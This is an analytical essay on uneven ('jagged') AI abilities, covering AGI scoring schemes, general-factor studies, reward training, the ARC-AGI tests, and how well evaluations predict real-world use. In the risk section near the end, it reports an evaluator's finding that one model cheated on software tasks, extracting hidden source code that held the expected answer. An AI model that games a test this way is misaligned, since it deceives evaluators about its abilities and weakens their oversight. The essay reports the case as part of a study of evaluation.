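Measuring a whole range of abilities avoids some of the arguments over examples. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, including Marcus, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can at least match "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most major intelligence tests draw on, to choose ten broad abilities, and gives each a maximum of 10 points.

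| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Memory storage means retaining new information, such as the name of someone the user introduced yesterday, and both models scored zero on it. On retrieval, both could produce ideas quickly but scored zero out of four on avoiding invented facts. A score of 100 represents someone who has mastered every ability on the list, so many educated people would score lower. As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues had not added newer models to the project's website, and current models may have quite different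 profiles.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that strong abilities can hide weak ones. A model with a large context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) can handle a whole project without long-term memory, unless the work takes days or weeks. A search tool can make up for poor recall. The researchers call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. But people also rely on notebooks and reference books, and if the only test is whether the work gets done, there is no reason to disallow such aids.

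The total score is the arithmetic mean of the ten ability scores, so strengths can offset weaknesses. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on memory storage would score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues say that such a system would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile alongside the total. A geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is zero if any score is zero. Because GPT-5 scores zero on memory storage, its geometric mean is 0%, although its arithmetic mean is 57%. If it scored three out of ten on memory storage, its arithmetic mean would rise to 60% and its geometric mean to 54%.

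In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) argues for a stricter average because abilities depend on one another, as reasoning does on working memory. Fourati gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, but only by replacing its zero score with one-millionth of full marks; one-thousandth would have given about 31%. Fourati's preferred measure averages the results of many rules, from the arithmetic mean to one stricter than the geometric mean, and gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%. In support, Fourati cites GPT-5's scores of between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, one of Chollet's puzzle tests. This is weak evidence, because percentages on unrelated scales don't have to match.

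A geometric mean also gives strange results for people. A blind person would get zero for visual processing and therefore zero overall. David Duffy, commenting on Daily Nous, compares a model's inability to recall earlier conversations to Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, and does not think such deficits rule out general intelligence. The result also depends on how finely the abilities are divided. With a long enough list of skills, almost everyone would score zero on at least one. GPT-5 scored seven out of ten for on-the-spot reasoning but zero for adapting to unstated rules, one of the five parts of that ability, so a geometric mean of the parts would be zero.

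### Do models' abilities rise together?

The general factor concerns differences between test-takers, so researchers have looked for it in large collections of models. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and analyzed the 591 that remained after they removed apparent near-copies. Scores on all 12 tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance in scores, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

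Ilić and Gignac got the 66% by estimating each test's correlation with the factor, squaring each correlation, and averaging the 12 squares. Each square is the share of that test's variance that the factor accounts for.

The higher figure does not mean that models' abilities are more unified than people's. Half of the 12 tests had more than 500 questions, which makes scores more precise and raises correlations. None of the tests measured spatial ability. The models also varied greatly in size, and those with more parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) generally scored higher on the general factor. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement (acquired knowledge and expertise).

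Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found a similar pattern across major benchmarks. The median correlation between models' rankings was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch cautions that including models from many years inflates such correlations, because a 2025 model beats a 2019 model at almost everything.

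Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* considers two explanations for why models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. The "deep" explanation is that a single underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks. The "contingent" explanation is that the abilities are separate, but developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case. Epoch also found a smaller second dimension in the scores, and models that rank high on it are strong at using tools over many steps but weak in vision and mathematics. Claude models scored highest on this dimension, which Epoch takes as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding. If that explanation is right, closing one gap in a model's abilities will do little to close the others.

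In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) argues that the general factor has weakened. Krakauer applied principal component analysis to scores on four benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics and programming. This method finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variance.

| Models released | Number of models | Variance captured |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
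| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that the arrival of reasoning models split ability into depth of reasoning and breadth of recall, but acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm this. Even if four models' scores on four tests were random and unrelated, one component would capture about 60% of the variance on average. Across all 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, one component captured 90% of the variance, and still captured 77% after Krakauer removed the general improvement over time. So it is well established that these models share a strong general factor, but not that this factor has weakened.

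A strong general factor still does not mean that any single model is equally good at everything, because correlations ignore the average score on each test. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores have no variance and the test drops out of the analysis. In Hendrycks and colleagues' table, for example, memory storage stayed at zero from GPT-4 to GPT-5, while seven of the ten abilities improved, as one would expect if abilities rise together.

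### People and models on the same scale

To find gaps that all models share, researchers have to compare them with people. An analysis from September 2026 extended Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, to include people. One score could not describe both people and models, because most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. The analysis therefore estimated four abilities for each test-taker and compared models with nine groups of people, from the average person to committees of experts.

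| Ability | The best models compared with people |
|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every group |
| Long tasks, such as software projects | About level with skilled generalists |
| Abstract puzzles | Probably above the average person, but below experts |
| Older question-answering tests | Unknown, because no current model has taken the main ones |

On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the best model scored 94.6%, experts in the relevant field 81.2%, and skilled generalists 22%, slightly below chance. The analysts think such results reflect breadth of recall more than the ability to do science. They expect models to match experts on abstract puzzles by spring 2027 and the top human performers by mid-2028 if recent trends continue.

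These estimates rest on very little data, because only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, or about six per test-taker. At first, repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of abilities. To get consistent sets, the analysts had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that new versions of a model tend to improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed people differently, and in those runs the best models were still below the average person on abstract puzzles.

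The analysis also assumes that strength in one ability can offset weakness in another on the same benchmark, as high scores offset low ones in an arithmetic mean. The analysts tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but it never converged on an answer. The data therefore can't yet show how much a model's weakest abilities limit the others.

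## Checking whether the gaps close

By 2026, many of the best-known examples of jaggedness had disappeared. One explanation is that jaggedness is temporary, and that models' weak points improve along with their overall ability until no important ones remain. Another is that developers patch weaknesses one at a time as people point them out, while new ones turn up elsewhere. A well-known failure would soon disappear under either explanation, so its disappearance isn't evidence for one over the other.

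General improvement and patching should produce different results on tasks that nobody trained for. If improvement is general, a new model should beat its predecessor on an unfamiliar kind of test at the first attempt. If developers are patching individual gaps, scores on each new kind of test should start low and rise only once developers start working on it.

### Training with verifiable rewards

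A verifiable reward is a training signal from an automatic check, such as whether a final answer is correct or a program passes its tests. The developer collects problems with solutions that can be checked this way. The model writes several attempts at each problem, including its working, and the checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the tokens in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable. This repeats over many problems.

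A common method compares each attempt's reward with the average reward for the same problem. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need many problems that the model can sometimes solve and whose answers are easy to check, which mathematics and programming provide.

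In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy (2025) attributes most of that year's progress to this kind of training. Because the checks are objective, developers could run it for much longer than earlier fine-tuning, and models developed their own strategies, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations. Karpathy concludes that abilities "spike" near subjects where answers can be checked. In 2024 he had expected better training to remove jaggedness, but his 2025 review describes training as one of its causes too.

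The same account led him to distrust benchmarks, because a program can check the answers to nearly all of them, which makes them easy to train for.

In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) extend the idea beyond verifiable rewards. They argue that progress stalls wherever training data and tests are sparse, and that much human thinking leaves little trace in text, such as noticing that an approach isn't working and changing it. They asked leading models of late 2025 for a web page for practicing three chess endgames, each winnable in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of competent code for the board but usually included invalid positions, which they could have checked with a chess library the program had already loaded. Mineault and colleagues expect developers to fix this failure, but think others like it will be just as hard to predict.

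They also examined how success rates fall as tasks get longer. If a model has the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of work, its chance of finishing a task of length *t* is e^(−λt), where λ is the error rate. It then succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of length 0.223/λ and 50% of the time on tasks of length 0.693/λ. The ratio of the first length to the second is 0.32 whatever the error rate. Models since GPT-4 have had a ratio of about 0.2, so their risk of failure declines somewhat as a task goes on. For people the ratio is 0.04, so their risk declines more.

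Between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos, the length of task that models complete half the time grew from 4 minutes to 16 hours, but the ratio stayed the same. Mineault and colleagues infer that newer models make fewer errors per step but have not become more like people in how they recover from them. The comparison with people is less certain than the trend among models, because any group of people includes some who lack the skill for a task, however short it is, and that lowers the ratio even if nobody recovers from mistakes.

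### Toner's reasons and Pueyo's reply

Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's policy research center CSET, expects jaggedness to last. In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, she begins with the difficulty of checking some kinds of work. Nobody can quickly score a business strategy, because its results take years to appear. Planning children's summer camps is not intellectually demanding, but it is hard to say what a model should be rewarded for.

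Another reason is that some work depends on context that is hard to give a model. A programmer can paste code into a prompt, but Toner gives the example of a colleague who manages grants through several awkward university systems, with partly outdated guidance, and has to know whom to ask when something goes wrong. Toner also distinguishes cooperative settings, such as a scientist's own research, from those where an opponent is trying to make the model fail. Finally, many jobs that look purely mental depend on experience of the physical world. A laboratory scientist can advise a colleague over a video call partly because of decades spent building and repairing equipment.

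Some of these are obstacles to using AI rather than signs of low intelligence. A very able new employee wouldn't know Georgetown's systems either, and a person who can't work with their hands isn't less intelligent because of it. But the employee would learn the systems within a few months, so the comparison depends on whether a model can learn from experience in the same way. Toner also accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all tasks, and is mainly interested in the order in which it gains abilities.

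Mollick's *The Shape of AI* reports a reply from the writer Tomas Pueyo that human ability is mostly fixed while AI's is growing, so a model's weak points may pass human level even if they remain weaker than its strengths. A model three standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and half a standard deviation above it in planning would still be jagged, but the planning gap would not show that it falls short of people.

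This reply holds only if the weakest abilities improve at all. Mollick's counterexample is memory, where Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero for storing new information. He also expects uneven progress, because companies concentrate on whatever limits their systems. Models were already good at summarizing documents but made dull slides, because they had to write code to draw them. Once Google's image generator could produce legible text, whole presentations became possible. A sudden improvement like this comes from fixing one weakness, as the patching account predicts, but it can extend a model's abilities across many tasks.

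### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet designed ARC-AGI to measure how well a system handles problems it has not practiced. In the first version, from 2019, each item shows a few pairs of grids made of colored squares. In each pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, for instance by filling every enclosed shape with one color. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

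On Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024. In December 2024 Chollet announced that OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, had scored 75.7% at a cost of about $20 a task. It scored 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, which would cost roughly $3,400 a task at the same price per unit of computing. Chollet estimated that paying a person would cost about $5 a task. According to Chollet, as quoted by Willison, o3 searched through many possible chains of reasoning for one that worked. He defines intelligence as efficient learning, and by that definition the high cost makes the result less impressive. OpenAI had also trained o3 on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles, so the model had already seen this kind of task.

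ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same format with harder puzzles. People with no training can solve each puzzle, though no single person would necessarily solve them all. GPT-5 scored at most 18%, and the best entry in that year's public competition scored 24%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning entry in December 2026 scored 91.25% and that four teams passed 85%.

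A high score on these puzzles does not require broad ability, so on its own it is little evidence of breadth. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 on the competition's public leaderboard. Several copies of an open model each write and test programs that transform the grids, and a further stage inspects and revises their answers. Frieder credits the score to many separate choices in design and training rather than to any single component. Faisal also mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69%. That is about twice GPT-5's best score, from a model thousands of times smaller than the leading chatbots.

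ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple video games that come without instructions or a stated goal. A player has to try actions, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize (2026), the foundation that runs the tests, points out that models can't memorize the games used for scoring because those are hidden.

OpenAI's models at first scored very low on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026). Sol had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the low score puzzled the company. Part of the cause was the test software, which discarded the model's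 private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves from the record as a game went on, so Sol had to work out each game repeatedly. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the older history instead, Sol's score in OpenAI's own comparison rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output.

Later models did far better both in the standard arrangement, where a model carries forward only the notes it saves, and with a provider adapter, which also preserves the model's reasoning between moves.

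| Model | Standard | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Letting a model keep its reasoning seems fair when comparing it with a person, since people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The lower scores still show a weakness, because a person who had to rely on written notes could learn to write better ones.

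Efficiency also improved. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and used them to plan its moves. At least for small, orderly worlds, this is a counterexample to a broad version of LeCun's claim that language models lack a world model. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models, called the result impressive but not proof of AGI. He wants to know how robust the ability is and expects it to work best where answers can be checked.

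Games fit that description, because a program can tell whether a player has won. Hiding the test games prevents memorization, but developers can still train models on similar games, so the results are compatible with patching. The history of the series is also compatible with patching, since leading models scored very low at first on each new version. But models took five years to do well on the first version and about six months on the third. Patching explains that difference only if developers have become much quicker at it.

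The low starting scores also partly reflect selection, since researchers design new tests around what current models can't do and would find something to test even if few gaps remained. The kind of task they have to use is a better sign of whether the gaps are closing. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will require genuinely new ideas. Many people would struggle with that too, so the series may be running out of puzzles that are easy for people and hard for machines. The first scores on ARC-AGI-4 will be more informative than later ones, because developers won't have had a chance to prepare for it.

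### Sutskever, Patel and learning on the job

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models generalize dramatically worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practices for 10,000 hours and learns every technique, while the other practices for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student because developers choose training problems with the benchmarks in mind.

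The comparison explains how a model can score well and still do disappointing work, but it does not measure how much worse models generalize than people do. GPT-6 Astra learned each unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people, which is some evidence against a strong version of the claim. Sutskever could answer that the model needed far more practice than a person before it saw those games.

Patel's own doubts were about continual learning, or lasting improvement from experience while in use. In a 2025 essay, he imagined teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending them away after a mistake, and giving written advice to the next student, who has never played. No instructions would be good enough, he argued. People become useful at work by building up context and learning from their mistakes, whereas a model starts each session in the same state. Notes help, and the agents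 that Frieder built for ARC-AGI-3 record confirmed rules and failed hypotheses in files, but the model itself does not change while it plays.

In November 2026 Patel said he expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He had previously expected superintelligence to take most of a decade or longer. A major reason for the change was the speed of progress in mathematics. This doesn't refute his argument about continual learning, because proving a theorem doesn't require months of experience in a particular workplace. But it weakens the inference that the gap will last, because AI that matched the best researchers could work on its own memory problem. Toner gives this as a standard reason for expecting jaggedness to end.

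### Research mathematics and paid work

AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In 2026 they moved from contest problems, which have known answers, to open ones. Besides the cycle double cover conjecture, OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem with an outside force acting on the fluid, and the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis.

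No model could have memorized these proofs, because they did not exist before. The results therefore rule out the view that models only repeat what they have read. They are less useful for deciding whether improvement is general, because developers can check answers most easily in mathematics and have trained models most heavily on it. If Karpathy's account is right, the largest advances should come there.

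The Remote Labor Index uses paid work, which is more varied. AI agents are given real freelance projects, and the score is the share of projects on which their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Such a rise across different kinds of project is hard to attribute to a few narrow fixes, though the model still fell short on more than half of the projects.

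*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organization. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Mollick's trials of Fable 5.2 that month suggest what is missing. When he asked the model to turn a small USB keyboard into a game console, it read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard and wrote six games that worked the first time, although he could find no public instructions for this. When he asked it to launch a business, it screened 22 ideas and designed a newsletter about upcoming public works, based on the agendas of 201 local governments. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced such a plan, but he stopped before finding out whether the model could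 run the business.

The model failed at taste, judgment and detecting its own faults. In the Auden course, it confidently explained the rhythm and wording of poems without taking into account what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, so it was able to do better but had not identified the problems itself. Mineault and colleagues found much the same with the chess positions. Taste is also hard to check automatically, which fits Karpathy's and Toner's accounts. However, one person's trials can't show how common such failures are.

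Mollick found gaps that were narrower than those he had called "Jagged AGI" in 2025 and different in kind, so neither account of jaggedness is fully right about this period.

### Assessing risk

Uneven abilities make it hard to judge from a single score what a system can do. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model with the highest overall score on Epoch's index was behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes AI abilities as jagged and warns that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how systems perform in use.

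Even a narrow measurement can be ambiguous. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. Extracting the code was a failure at the assigned task, but it was also evidence of an ability that matters for security.

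A system can be dangerous without being generally intelligent, because it needs only the abilities that a particular harm requires and a person can supply the rest. A model that finds serious flaws in software is useful to an attacker even if it can't count coffee mugs. Evaluators therefore have to test the relevant abilities directly, with the most effective setup a user could build. An evaluator who had tested GPT-5.6 Sol only with the standard ARC-AGI-3 software would have missed almost two-thirds of what it could do.
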